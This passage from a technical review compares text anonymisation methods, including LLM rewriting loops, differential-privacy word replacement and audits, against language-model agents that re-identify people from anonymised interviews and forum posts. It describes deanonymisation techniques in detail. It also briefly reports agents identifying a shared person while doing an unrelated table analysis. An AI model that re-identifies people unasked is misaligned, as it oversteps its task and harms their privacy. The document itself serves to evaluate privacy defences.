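They suggest drawing the value at random from all the options, including the true one, but leave this for future work. With two options, about half the texts would then point to the true value, but an attacker couldn't tell which half. An attacker with web access, like those in *AgentDoxx* (2026), might also check whether a false detail fits the rest of the text.

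IncogniText's false clues lower its utility scores. A model that rated readability, meaning and invented content gave the ordinary loop 98.8 out of 100 on the synthetic conversations and IncogniText 92.2. On the real posts, the scores were 98.0 and 87.5. Frikha and colleagues argue that the model wrongly penalises the false clues, because the writer of the text wants them there. That is reasonable for an anecdote on a forum, but much less so if a 30-year-old asks about chest pain and the edited post makes them 45, because the replies will be advice for a 45-year-old. A researcher who later studies the posts would also be relying on false details about the people who wrote them.

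### Refilling only what changed

Adversarial anonymisation is good at finding revealing phrases, but it often replaces them with something needlessly vague. AURA, the system in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (May 2026), uses the loop to find the phrases and then writes the replacements afresh:

1. Language models draw up a list of attributes to protect and a profile of what a researcher would want to keep, such as opinions, habits and events.
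2. The adversarial loop rewrites the text for up to five rounds.
3. AURA compares the result with the original and turns every changed stretch into a numbered blank.
4. A model refills the blanks. It sees the original words, the loop's replacements and the profile, and tries to restore as much harmless detail as it can. It can't change anything outside the blanks. It produces four complete sets of replacements, which give four versions of the text.
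5. Further model calls rate each version for leaks and lost content, and check five areas, such as occupation and region, for too much detail. AURA rejects versions that are too specific in more than two areas, then picks the one that leaks least. Lost content only breaks ties.

The comparison in step 3 turns a method that rewrites whole texts into one that locates words, without relying on the model's description of what it changed. But if the loop changed a harmless phrase unnecessarily, that phrase also becomes a blank, and any clue the loop missed stays in the text.

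In one synthetic example, the speaker runs a small prepared-food business and teaches cooking workshops at a kitchen store. The loop changes this to working "in services" and teaching classes "related to my field". AURA changes it to "I work as a caterer and teach cooking sessions".

### The test on 53 interviews

The test used Anthropic's published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. The researchers first ran a web-search agent on all the interviews and kept the 53 that it linked to a particular person or small group, such as a paper's authors, with evidence they could check. None of the interviewees has confirmed a match. After each method had edited the 53 transcripts, three models with web search tried to identify the speakers. An attack succeeded if any name on the model's list of candidates was right.

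To measure what survived, the researchers listed 340 facts about who the speakers are and 732 about how they use AI. They paired each identity fact with each AI-use fact from the same interview, which gave 4,758 pairs. For example, one pair joins "health services researcher" with a habit of keeping valued analytical work away from AI. A pair counts as kept only if a judge model can recover both facts from the edited text. The measure suits studies of how different kinds of people use AI.

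The table shows how many of the 53 speakers were identified and what share of pairs was kept. "Eight attributes" means the usual set, such as age, location and occupation. The test also covered DP-MLM, which replaces words at random under differential privacy.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, eight attributes plus text-specific ones, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
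| AURA, eight attributes plus text-specific ones, Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| AURA, eight attributes plus text-specific ones, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, text-specific attributes only, GPT-4.1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 69.4% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, eight attributes, Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 74.7% |
| AURA, eight attributes, Qwen3.5-35B | 3 | 12 | 5 | 72.9% |
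| Adversarial loop, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, minimal prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |

The table has no row for the unedited transcripts. The earlier agent identified all 53 speakers, but these three attackers might not have.

The cleanest comparison is between AURA and the loop when both use the same eight attributes and GPT-4.1. The attackers identified an average of 10.67 speakers after AURA and 11 after the loop, while AURA kept 72.7% of the pairs and the loop kept 66.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.4-point difference runs from 0.1 to 12.7, so refilling the blanks probably helps, but the benefit could be close to zero.

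AURA's advantage here comes entirely from facts about the speaker. It kept 75.3% of them, while the loop kept 67.4%. The loop kept slightly more of the facts about AI use, 95.9% against 95.1%. Facts about the speaker are also the most likely to identify someone, so the extra detail may have made the transcripts less safe, but 53 interviews are too few to tell. GPT-5.4-mini identified 14 speakers after AURA and 12 after the loop, and the confidence intervals for those rates are 15% to 40% and 12% to 36%.

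The attacks are also somewhat random. When the researchers repeated 51 attacks on identical texts on the same day, three had a different outcome, so a gap of one or two speakers means very little.

### A longer list of things to hide

Adding text-specific attributes made a much bigger difference than refilling the blanks. With GPT-4.1, the average number of speakers identified fell from 10.67 to 3.33, and AURA still kept 72.0% of the pairs. Across all the AURA versions with text-specific attributes, the attackers identified between zero and seven speakers.

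To build the longer list, a search agent first tries to identify the speaker from the original transcript. A model then turns the evidence the agent used into categories, such as research area, software or publication history. The eight standard attributes, which come from work on forum comments, miss much of this evidence. A scientist's age and income may be of little use in a search, but an unusual combination of instrument and method can lead straight to a paper.

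The defence therefore learns from an attack much like the one in the test. But the two Qwen versions did about as well as the GPT-4.1 version using lists from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wasn't one of the three final attackers, so the list doesn't seem to work only against the model that helped produce it. The improvement also appeared with all three attackers and all three editing models, which makes it more convincing than any single row. Still, zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%.

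The longer list takes effect in the loop, before AURA creates any blanks, so it would probably help the ordinary loop too. The researchers tested the loop only with the eight standard attributes.

### What a single short prompt achieved

Presidio kept 95.6% of the pairs, but GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 of the 53 speakers from its output. The same attacker identified six or seven from the output of AURA with the longer list. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with a small sample.

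The minimal prompt asked GPT-4.1 or a similar model to remove sensitive information so that nobody could re-identify the speaker, while keeping the insights. The attackers then identified an average of 13.67 speakers, under three more than after the loop. The rewrite kept 87.0% of the pairs, 20.7 points more than the loop did (confidence interval 14.3 to 27.3). On these two measures, the loop's extra rounds of attack and editing added little measurable privacy and removed considerably more content. Only the longer list of attributes clearly protected speakers better than the minimal prompt.

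The detailed prompt did much worse on privacy, with an average of 26.67 speakers identified. Its instructions were to make small, local edits and to generalise without inventing anything. The minimal prompt had no rule against invention, and the model seems to have invented more as a result. When people checked 16 passages from each method, they found false information in half of those from the minimal prompt, compared with 31% for the detailed prompt and 19% for the loop. In a larger sample of 122 passages from AURA, 13% contained false information.

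Some of the short prompt's protection may therefore have come from false details that misled the attackers, much as in IncogniText but by accident. Counting the facts that survive can't detect this, because a rewrite can add invented details without lowering the score. With samples of only 16, the true share of passages with false information after the minimal prompt could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

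AURA's replacements aren't always true either. In one paraphrased example, it changed someone nearing the end of their doctoral research to someone who had "recently finished a research project", and in another it changed a supervisor to a colleague. Both replacements kept the point about AI, so the measure of AI-related facts showed no loss, but a researcher comparing students with established scientists would have put both speakers in the wrong group.

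## Replacing words at random under differential privacy

False values like those IncogniText inserts may no longer mislead an attacker who knows the method. Differential privacy limits how much the output can reveal about the original to any attacker, even one who knows the whole procedure and has unlimited computing power. A differentially private procedure picks its output at random, with probabilities that can't depend too strongly on the original.

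### The limit and its metric version

A procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every possible output z,

probability of z from x ≤ e^ε × probability of z from x′

where e is about 2.718 and ε is the privacy budget. Suppose an attacker thinks a hidden word is equally likely to be "Edinburgh" or "Glasgow". Whatever the output, it can shift those odds to at most e^ε to 1. The attacker can therefore become at most 52.5% sure of one city at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1, 95% sure at ε = 3 and 99.995% sure at ε = 10. Nothing anyone does to the output afterwards can weaken this limit.

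In the original definition, x and x′ are two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. People who sanitise their own text before anyone else sees it need the stricter local version, in which any two inputs count as neighbours. Any given output must then be almost as probable whether the original word was "teapot" or "Edinburgh". Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, note that this strong assumption often makes it hard to keep text both private and useful.

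Most word-level methods therefore use metric differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε × distance). The distance measures how much two words differ in meaning, so protection weakens as words get further apart. At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of 1.6 if "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow" are 0.5 apart, and a factor of 148 if "Edinburgh" and "teapot" are 5 apart. An attacker may then learn that the hidden word is a city but not which one. That may be enough protection for a city, but it is much less adequate for a diagnosis if "cancer" is mostly replaced with other serious illnesses.

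### Drawing one word

One type of method adds noise to a word's vector, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. Feyisetan and colleagues published an early version in 2020. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, describe its steps:

1. Look up the word's vector, which has 300 numbers in the version they tested.
2. Add random noise to the vector. A smaller ε means more noise.
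3. Output the word whose vector is nearest to the result.

If a word has few close neighbours, the nearest word after step 3 is often the original. A later variant changes the distance measure to deal with this. Another variant, 1-Diffractor, is much faster because it arranges words in one-dimensional lists and moves a random distance along them.

The other type makes a weighted random draw from a set of candidates. SanText and CusText both do this, and more similar words get higher weights. With similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard formula is

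weight of a candidate = e^(ε × similarity / 2)

chance of a candidate = its weight / sum of all the weights

The exponent is halved because a different original word can change both the candidate's weight and the sum, each by a factor of up to e^(ε/2). Together, these changes alter the candidate's probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose the original word is "Edinburgh" and there are five candidates with these invented similarities.

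| Candidate | Similarity | Weight at ε = 3 | Chance at ε = 0.1 | Chance at ε = 3 | Chance at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 1.0 | 4.48 | 20.5% | 35.9% | 67.3% |
| Glasgow | 0.8 | 3.32 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| Dublin | 0.5 | 2.12 | 20.0% | 17.0% | 5.5% |
| Paris | 0.3 | 1.57 | 19.8% | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| teapot | 0 | 1.00 | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.5% |

To make the draw at ε = 3, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.359 gives "Edinburgh", and the next 0.266 of the range, up to 0.625, gives "Glasgow". If the number is 0.55, the output is "Glasgow".

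The original word is also a candidate, and at ε = 10 it is kept two times in three. The protection comes from the attacker's not knowing whether it was kept. At ε = 3, "Glasgow" comes out 26.6% of the time when the original is "Edinburgh", and would come out 35.9% of the time if the original were "Glasgow" with the same similarities to the other places. Seeing "Glasgow" therefore shifts the odds towards Glasgow over Edinburgh by a factor of only 1.35, although the formal limit is 20.

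The number of candidates matters too. With 10,000 more words as unrelated as "teapot", a draw at ε = 3 would produce one of the four cities about once in 870 tries. CusText avoids this by giving each word a short list of possible replacements. The privacy guarantee then covers only words that share a list, because a replacement that isn't on a word's list rules that word out as the original.

### From one word to a document

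When a procedure randomises several words of the same text, their budgets add up. A text of 100 words, each randomised at ε = 3, has a total of ε = 300. The number e^300 has 131 digits, so an attacker could become practically certain of the original without the guarantee being broken. Keeping the total at 3 would leave ε = 0.03 for each word, and the five options in the draw above would be almost equally likely.

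The budget of 300 applies to two texts that differ in every word. If they differ in one word, the limit is still e^3. But if thirty words point to the writer's town, changing the town could change all thirty, which gives a budget of 90.

DP-BART, which Igamberdiev and Habernal published in 2023, randomises whole documents. BART is a language model with an encoder, which turns text into numbers, and a decoder, which turns numbers back into text. DP-BART limits the encoder's numbers to a narrow range, adds noise, and has the decoder write a new text from the result. The budget applies to the whole document, with a small extra allowance called δ. The new text can differ in length from the original, whereas word-by-word replacement reveals how many words the original had.

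But every possible document now counts as a neighbour of every other, so a small budget requires an enormous amount of noise. According to *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, methods of this kind need budgets of around 1,000 to produce meaningful text, which gives a formal limit of e^1000, even less informative than e^300.

### Giving sensitive words less of the budget

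Dividing the budget equally gives "castle" as much protection as "jump". In *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, Meisenbacher and colleagues give sensitive words a smaller share, and therefore more noise. They average five scores for each word, after putting them on a common scale:

- Information content is higher for rarer nouns and verbs.
- Part of speech gives verbs and nouns the highest weights.
- Named entity is 1 for names of people, places and organisations, and 0 for other words.
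- Word importance is higher if the word's meaning differs more from the rest of the text.
- Sentence difference measures how much the meaning of the text changes without the word.

The paper's single equation doesn't determine the shares, but the description fits shares in inverse proportion to the scores:

word's budget = total budget × (1 / its score) / sum of (1 / score) over all words

Suppose "Edinburgh" scores 1, "gun" 0.5 and "jump" 0.25. The inverses of these scores are 1, 2 and 4, so a total budget of 7 gives the words 1, 2 and 4 respectively, instead of the 2.33 each would get from an equal split.

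Four of the five scores measure how informative or central a word is, not how much it reveals about its author. The part-of-speech weights reflect how common each type of word was in tweets, so numbers get a weight of 2 and verbs 15, although a number may be the writer's age. Each word's share of the budget also depends on the private text, since it changes with the words around it. The usual rule for adding budgets assumes that the shares don't depend on the text, so the metric guarantee for the total would need a separate proof.

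The table gives the results for DP-BART at ε = 1000. The attacker is adaptive, meaning it trained on text sanitised in the same way. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original | Whole budget or equal shares | Allocated by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: author of a Yelp review (10 people) | 95.90 | 61.21 | 37.30 |
| Attacker: author of a blog post (10 people) | 58.64 | 21.77 | 13.58 |
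| Attacker: sex of a Trustpilot reviewer | 72.16 | 62.48 | 58.12 |
| Utility: praise or complaint on Yelp | 95.09 | 93.99 | 93.53 |
| Utility: topic of a BBC article (5 topics) | 98.73 | 90.48 | 33.86 |
| Utility: praise or complaint in film reviews | 95.13 | 87.77 | 50.20 |

Allocation clearly improved privacy. On Trustpilot, always answering "male" would be right 58.09% of the time, so the attacker had almost no advantage left after allocation. On Yelp, the most frequent author wrote 17.6% of the test reviews. Before allocation, the attacker kept about 0.56 of its advantage over always guessing that author, calculated as (61.21 − 17.6) / (95.90 − 17.6). After allocation, it kept 0.25.

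The Yelp utility score understates the damage because, as noted earlier, always answering "positive" would be right 93.53% of the time. With allocation, the classifier got exactly this score at all three DP-BART budgets. The damage is clearer on the film reviews, where the classifier did about as well as random guessing, and on the news articles, where it put two thirds under the wrong topic.

Much of this may have little to do with which words got less budget. The ordinary version of DP-BART appears to rewrite the document in one pass with the full budget of 1,000. The allocated version rewrites each sentence separately, so ten sentences get an average of 100 each. DP-BART already badly damaged the news articles at 500, the lowest setting in the paper. In one review, which mentions that the writer's eight-year-old loves a gift shop, the ordinary version kept the child's age. The allocated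 version removed it, but produced broken words and percent signs followed by generic remarks about being part of a community. A fairer test would divide the same budget among the same sentences, once equally and once unequally, and compare the results.

The word-level method, 1-Diffractor, provides a cleaner comparison, and its gains were much smaller. On Yelp at ε = 0.1 per word, the adaptive attacker's accuracy rose from 80.92% to 82.35%, which is within the variation between runs. At ε = 0.5 it fell from 92.16% to 88.44%. Across both methods and all datasets, allocation lowered the adaptive attacker's accuracy in 13 of 18 comparisons and the static attacker's in 15.

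The researchers also removed each score in turn, using 1-Diffractor on Yelp. Only the named-entity score consistently helped against the static attacker, which did better at every budget without it. Removing any other score usually made that attacker do worse.

### Recovering words from their neighbours

Besides the size of the budget, Mattern and colleagues object that word-level methods replace each word in isolation. The replacements often break the grammar and ignore the meaning of the surrounding words, which an attacker can use.

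Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, work out the best possible attack. The attacker should choose the original word that maximises

chance of drawing the output from that word × how common the word is × chance of the surrounding output given that word

Suppose that the draw above turned a word into "Glasgow" at ε = 3, and that Edinburgh and Glasgow are equally common in such comments. The output alone slightly favours Glasgow, because the chance of drawing "Glasgow" is 35.9% if the original word was "Glasgow" and 26.6% if it was "Edinburgh". But the sanitised text also contains "fortress" and "cannon". If these words are eight times as likely in a comment about Edinburgh, the odds become (26.6 / 35.9) × 8, or about 6 to 1 in favour of Edinburgh. The attacker is then 86% sure of the right city, even though every word was randomised.

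In practice, the attacker needs to know the sanitising procedure and have some similar texts. Tong and colleagues sanitised such texts and trained a small language model to judge whether a candidate word fits its sanitised surroundings. To save time, the attack considers only the candidates that look most likely without context. On sentences from film reviews at ε = 4, they report a 46.4% improvement in success rate over the strongest earlier attack.

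The attack is consistent with the guarantee. The limit for one word assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, but in real writing the other words carry information about that word. Adding up the budgets for all the words accounts for this, but the total is usually too large to rule out such an attack. The attack does undermine the practice of quoting a small ε per word as if it described the protection of the whole text.

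One response is to let a language model propose replacements that fit the context. Such models already choose each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model's scores stay within a fixed range, this draw satisfies differential privacy with

ε per token = 2 × range of the scores / temperature

With scores scaled to between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives ε = 2 per token. Mattern and colleagues used this approach to paraphrase text with GPT-2. DP-Prompt does the same with a newer model, while DP-MLM masks one token at a time and draws a replacement from a language model's predictions. These methods handle context better, but the per-token privacy budgets still add up.

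### Using the attacker's model for repairs

Tong and colleagues attacked only SanText and CusText, and used small models. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher and colleagues extended the test to vector-noise methods and larger models. They showed each model three pairs of sanitised and original texts, then asked it to restore other sanitised texts. A separate classifier tried to identify each text's author before and after restoration.

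The table gives the classifier's accuracy when GPT-4o mini did the restoring. On the original texts, the classifier was right for 95.0% of the Yelp reviews, written by ten people, and 38.0% of the emails from the energy company Enron, written by 28.

| Texts and method | Static, before | Static, after | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, vector noise, ε = 1 | 20.2% | 11.3% | 73.5% | 25.6% |
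| Yelp, 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.1 | 46.9% | 59.1% | 88.4% | 80.8% |
| Enron, vector noise, ε = 20 | 14.7% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
| Enron, 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.1 | 8.7% | 29.2% | 26.6% | 24.5% |

Restoration helped the static attacker in three of these four cases, and on the Enron emails it did so at every setting. That attacker was trained on ordinary prose, so it does better when the text looks like ordinary prose again. But the adaptive attacker did worse after restoration in all four cases. Measured by the stronger of the two attackers on each version, restoration improved privacy in three cases and slightly weakened it in the fourth.

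Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest using the attack to repair the sanitised text before releasing it. The formal guarantee still holds if the repairing model sees only sanitised text and examples that are safe to use, because processing the output cannot then weaken it. The repair also makes the text more fluent and usually changes its length, so an attacker can no longer tell how many words the original had.

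The large fall on Yelp, from 73.5% to 25.6%, came from text that had lost nearly all its content. Its similarity to the original was 0.17 before the repair and 0.24 after it, where 1 means an identical meaning. In one Enron email, the writer has talked to Karen about a weekend in Bolinas after a friend's birthday. After vector noise at ε = 1, the sanitised version starts "tabloid collingwood mules", which GPT-4o mini turned into a fluent message about Collingwood fans, a prosciutto party and Colorado's problems with pesticides. At ε = 20, GPT-4o mini's version still began with Karen and Bolinas and kept David and Nina, the couple they might have dinner with.

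Repair can also make a text less useful. A classifier sorting posts from a mental health forum into four topics, such as depression and anxiety, was right for 71.8% of the originals, 63.4% after vector noise at ε = 1, and 53.5% after GPT-4o mini repaired the noised versions. The static attacker's accuracy rose from 11.3% to 23.9%, but it would score the same by always naming the most frequent author, so the rise is not good evidence that repair helped it. The test set had only about 71 posts, so each one accounts for 1.4 percentage points.

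*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* tests whether noise is necessary when a language model rewrites the text. It uses PrivFill, which hides one sentence at a time and has a model write a new one from the surrounding text. After this noise-free rewriting, a classifier sorted 98.2% of BBC articles correctly, compared with 98.5% of the originals. When the same model rewrote the articles with differential privacy, the classifier sorted 96.6% correctly at ε = 2 per token and 90.0% at ε = 1.3. The noise-free version kept more of the content, but it didn't protect privacy better than the differentially private methods.

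### Equal budgets, unequal protection

In March 2026, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, published an audit of six methods at the same stated budgets. An attacker sees a rewritten text and two possible originals, and has to pick the right one. The audit converts its success rate p into an empirical budget:

empirical ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

An attacker who is right half the time gives an empirical ε of 0, and one who is right 90% of the time gives 2.2. To be cautious, the researchers use the lower end of the confidence interval for the attacker's success rate, p, so even 10,000 correct answers out of 10,000 give an ε of only about 7.54.

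DP-BART and ADePT, an older method that adds noise to whole sentences, stayed close to 0 even at stated budgets of 1,000 or more. Outputs from DP-Prompt, DP-MLM and the other two methods were much easier to trace. One test sentence began "I've only used it once and it helped!" and ended with a request not to share the writer's name or email address. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned it almost word for word, while DP-BART produced a fragment about the White House.

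Differences in units account for much of this. The budget is per sentence for ADePT and DP-BART but per token for DP-Prompt and DP-MLM, so a 20-token sentence at ε = 1000 per token has a total budget of 20,000. But the ranking stayed the same on one dataset after the researchers converted every budget to a per-sentence one, so the units can't be the whole explanation.

A second reason is that some models lose the original's content at any noise level. When the attacker was given DP-BART's noisy numbers instead of its text, it could match them to the original almost perfectly at high budgets, so the information had survived the noise and was lost in the decoder. DP-BART's text was even harder to trace at ε = 2,500 than at ε = 1,000, because the decoder tended to produce generic sentences from its training data. Mattern and colleagues' GPT-2 paraphraser was about equally easy to trace at every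 budget, because its output always bore little relation to the input.

A low empirical ε shows that these attackers failed, but a better one might succeed. Li and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter language model and a standard measure of similarity in meaning as attackers. They usually paired each original with a very different text, which makes the attacker's choice easier. The test measures whether the rewritten text can be traced to its source, so a text could pass and still reveal its author's age.

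The amount of data can also change how well a given budget appears to work. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) tested 1-Diffractor at ε = 0.5 per word on Yelp reviews by 50 people. With a tenth of the data, the adaptive attacker identified the author of 5.0% of the sanitised reviews, compared with 8.1% of the unsanitised ones. With all of the data, the figures were 29.3% and 63.5% respectively. The attacker therefore kept about 62% of its original accuracy in the small test and 46% in the large one, so the 5.0% alone would make the protection look much stronger than it was.

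### DP-MLM against search agents

The study that tested AURA on 53 interview transcripts also ran DP-MLM at seven privacy budgets. The table shows how many speakers each attacker identified and the percentages of single facts and pairs of facts that the judge model could still recover.

| ε per token | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Facts about the speaker | Facts about AI use | Pairs |
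|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22.1% | 47.1% | 14.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 72.1% | 68.7% | 51.2% |
| 70 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 71.8% | 74.7% | 56.4% |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 74.1% | 72.4% | 55.2% |
| 120 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 79.1% | 73.8% | 59.1% |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 77.1% | 74.9% | 59.3% |

At ε = 10, nobody was identified, but the text was unreadable. A sample passage starts "compassion anderson hz vascular". The protection came from replacing nearly every word with an unrelated one. The formal guarantee contributed little, since a transcript of 1,000 tokens at ε = 10 has a total privacy budget of 10,000.

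Most of the change happened between ε = 30 and ε = 50, where the share of pairs rose from 14.1% to 51.2% and the attackers began to succeed regularly. Raising ε further preserved little extra content. The attackers identified fewer speakers at ε = 140 than at ε = 120, but with 53 transcripts the difference could easily be due to chance.

No setting kept as many pairs as the ordinary adversarial loop, which kept 66.3%. At ε = 140, the attackers identified an average of 7.3 speakers, compared with 11 after the loop. AURA with its longer list of attributes did better than DP-MLM at ε = 140 on both measures.

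At ε = 140, DP-MLM kept 77.1% of the facts about the speaker, more than the loop's 67.4%, but only 74.9% of the facts about AI use, compared with the loop's 95.9%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* gives DP-MLM the same privacy budget for every token, so the method is about as likely to destroy a harmless remark about AI as a clue to the speaker's identity.

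## Testing sanitised text against agents that search the web

Most of the attackers in earlier sections saw only the sanitised text. An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can also search the web and compare the text with what it finds.

### How an agent gets from clues to a name

This invented interview answer contains no name, place or date:

> In winter I record the sound of lake ice cracking, with microphones I built for an old whale project. I mostly use AI to tidy up my plotting code.

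An agent picks out details that few people share, such as the ice recordings, and searches for pages that mention them. The results might include a conference paper by four people on the sounds of lake ice. The agent then checks the four names against the rest of the answer. If only one of them has also published on whales, that person is probably the speaker. Hundreds of people may study lake ice and thousands may record whales, but very few do both. If nobody fits, the agent tries another search.

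The same answer would do well in a test of attribute inference. An attacker could guess that the speaker is a scientist but would have little idea of their age, sex, income or home city. A re-identification test without web search could also miss the danger. *RAT-Bench*, for example, bases its risk estimate on a list of identifiers, which is unlikely to include home-made whale microphones. An editor that works from a standard list would leave such details in, which is why AURA did better with a list drawn up for each text.

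### Three demonstrations in early 2026

In January, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) described an attack on the interviews that Anthropic had published a month earlier, the source of AURA's 53 transcripts. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and an agent linked six of those to specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the speaker because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors leaves a few possible speakers. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

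Anthropic had removed some details from the transcripts before publishing them. It told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw interviews and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Some of the scientists had expressed doubts about their own technical skills or criticised the people they work with.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) reported a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. From these summaries, an agent identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish their own identity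 are probably easier to find than people who try to hide it.

They also tested a cheaper method that matches profiles without searching the web. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles when set so that 99% of its matches were correct. An older statistical method found the right account for 0.1% of the profiles at the same setting.

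*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, March 2026) repeated two well-known attacks that predate large language models. One used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given a noisy record of two films someone had rated, GPT-5 picked the right person's record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases. The original hand-built method was right in 56.0% of cases, or 60.2% with looser date matching, and Claude 4.5 in only 53.3%. The other attack used search histories that AOL released in 2006. An agent with web access identified ten people from 40 histories, and the researchers confirmed each one against public records. The researchers had picked those 40 histories for being rich in clues, so the result doesn't show how many AOL users are identifiable.

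Agents also sometimes linked records without being asked to, so an analyst might learn someone's identity without seeking it. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small invented tables with exactly one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%.

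### A test with known answers

None of the attacks on Anthropic's interviews can be checked against the speakers' real identities, because the speakers haven't confirmed who they are. *AgentDoxx* tried to identify people from all 1,250 interviews, and its agent confidently named someone for 72 of them, counting some second attempts. Only 42 of those names came up in at least three of four runs, and even a name that comes up every time could be wrong.

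The researchers created 822 interviews about people whose identities they knew. They started from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves, link to their websites and take questions. A language model extracted facts about each person from the linked pages. GPT-5.4-mini then used the facts to write an interview about AI at work, with hints in place of direct identifiers. Human reviewers checked any interview that two other models had flagged, and the researchers redacted all personal names. Thirty people tried to tell the results from Anthropic's real interviews and were right 49.3% of the time, which is close to chance.

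The attackers were nine models in 15 configurations. Some models ran both with and without search, and some ran at two levels of reasoning effort. An agent with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the search tool excluded all results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the speakers.

Finding the right page was much harder for the agents than recognising it. When the speaker's name appeared in the search results, they gave the right answer 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration found a page naming the speaker for only 53.3% of the interviews. Professors were the easiest to find, since their research and employers are widely listed online. On average, the agents confidently identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. All 822 people had put information about themselves online, so the risk should be lower for someone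 who hasn't.

### What each defence achieved

The researchers tested 12 of the configurations on 143 of the interviews. They chose only interviews whose speakers at least one attacker had identified, so the sample leans towards easy targets. Three attackers identified 97.2% of these speakers from the unedited text, although none identified even half of the full set.

| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Most successful attacker |
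|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entity masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase of learned spans | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Redaction of learned spans | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False values | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

"Learned spans" are the spans that a small model, trained on records of attacks, marked as revealing. To create the false values, a language model received the list of true facts about each speaker and replaced them in the interview with plausible false ones.

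The means include results from some weak attackers, one of which couldn't search at all. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to publish an interview, and there every defence left more than half of the speakers identifiable.

Rewording the learned spans protected people less than removing them. Similarly, paraphrases in the human rewrites in *Beyond PII* often kept the clue. Substituting false values protected people about as well as redaction, but several of the reasoning models noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

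Presidio, which did the entity masking, changed so few characters because the interviews contained hardly any names by then. On raw text it would presumably have removed more and lowered accuracy further, but that would not show how well it handles clues like the whale microphones.

The table doesn't prove that learned spans beat entity masking, because redacting them changed about six times as much text. Redacting the learned spans lowered mean accuracy by 40.0 points, and entity masking lowered it by 13.1. For each per cent of characters changed, that is about 15 points for the learned spans and 31 for entity masking. These rates don't show that entity masking is better either, because the first few cuts may remove the easiest clues. A fair comparison would let both methods change the same number of characters and include a control that removes random spans of the same length, but the paper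 does neither.

The researchers also didn't measure utility. A speaker's answers total about 800 words per interview, so 2.64% is roughly 20 words. Those words may be unimportant, or they may include the only description of the speaker's job. The false values changed even less text, but they may have made an interview useless for studying how different professions use AI.

### How the span finder learned from attacks

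Whether an attack succeeds or fails, it leaves a record of the agent's searches, which shows what the agent was relying on. In the lake ice example, the agent might have searched for ice recordings and whale microphones but not for plotting code.

The researchers gave such records to GPT-5.4-mini, along with the interview, the true facts about the speaker and the reasoning of three open models. For each interview, GPT-5.4-mini listed risky combinations of facts and quoted the spans that contained them. A check confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the interview. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on many personal computers, to mark similar spans. They used the 506 interviews that at least one attacker had solved and held back the 143 for testing, which apparently left 363 for training.

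The table compares Qwen's choices with those of its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, which marked 4.01% of the characters.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Characters marked | Share of its choices that match the teacher's | Share of the teacher's choices that it found |
|---|---|---|---|
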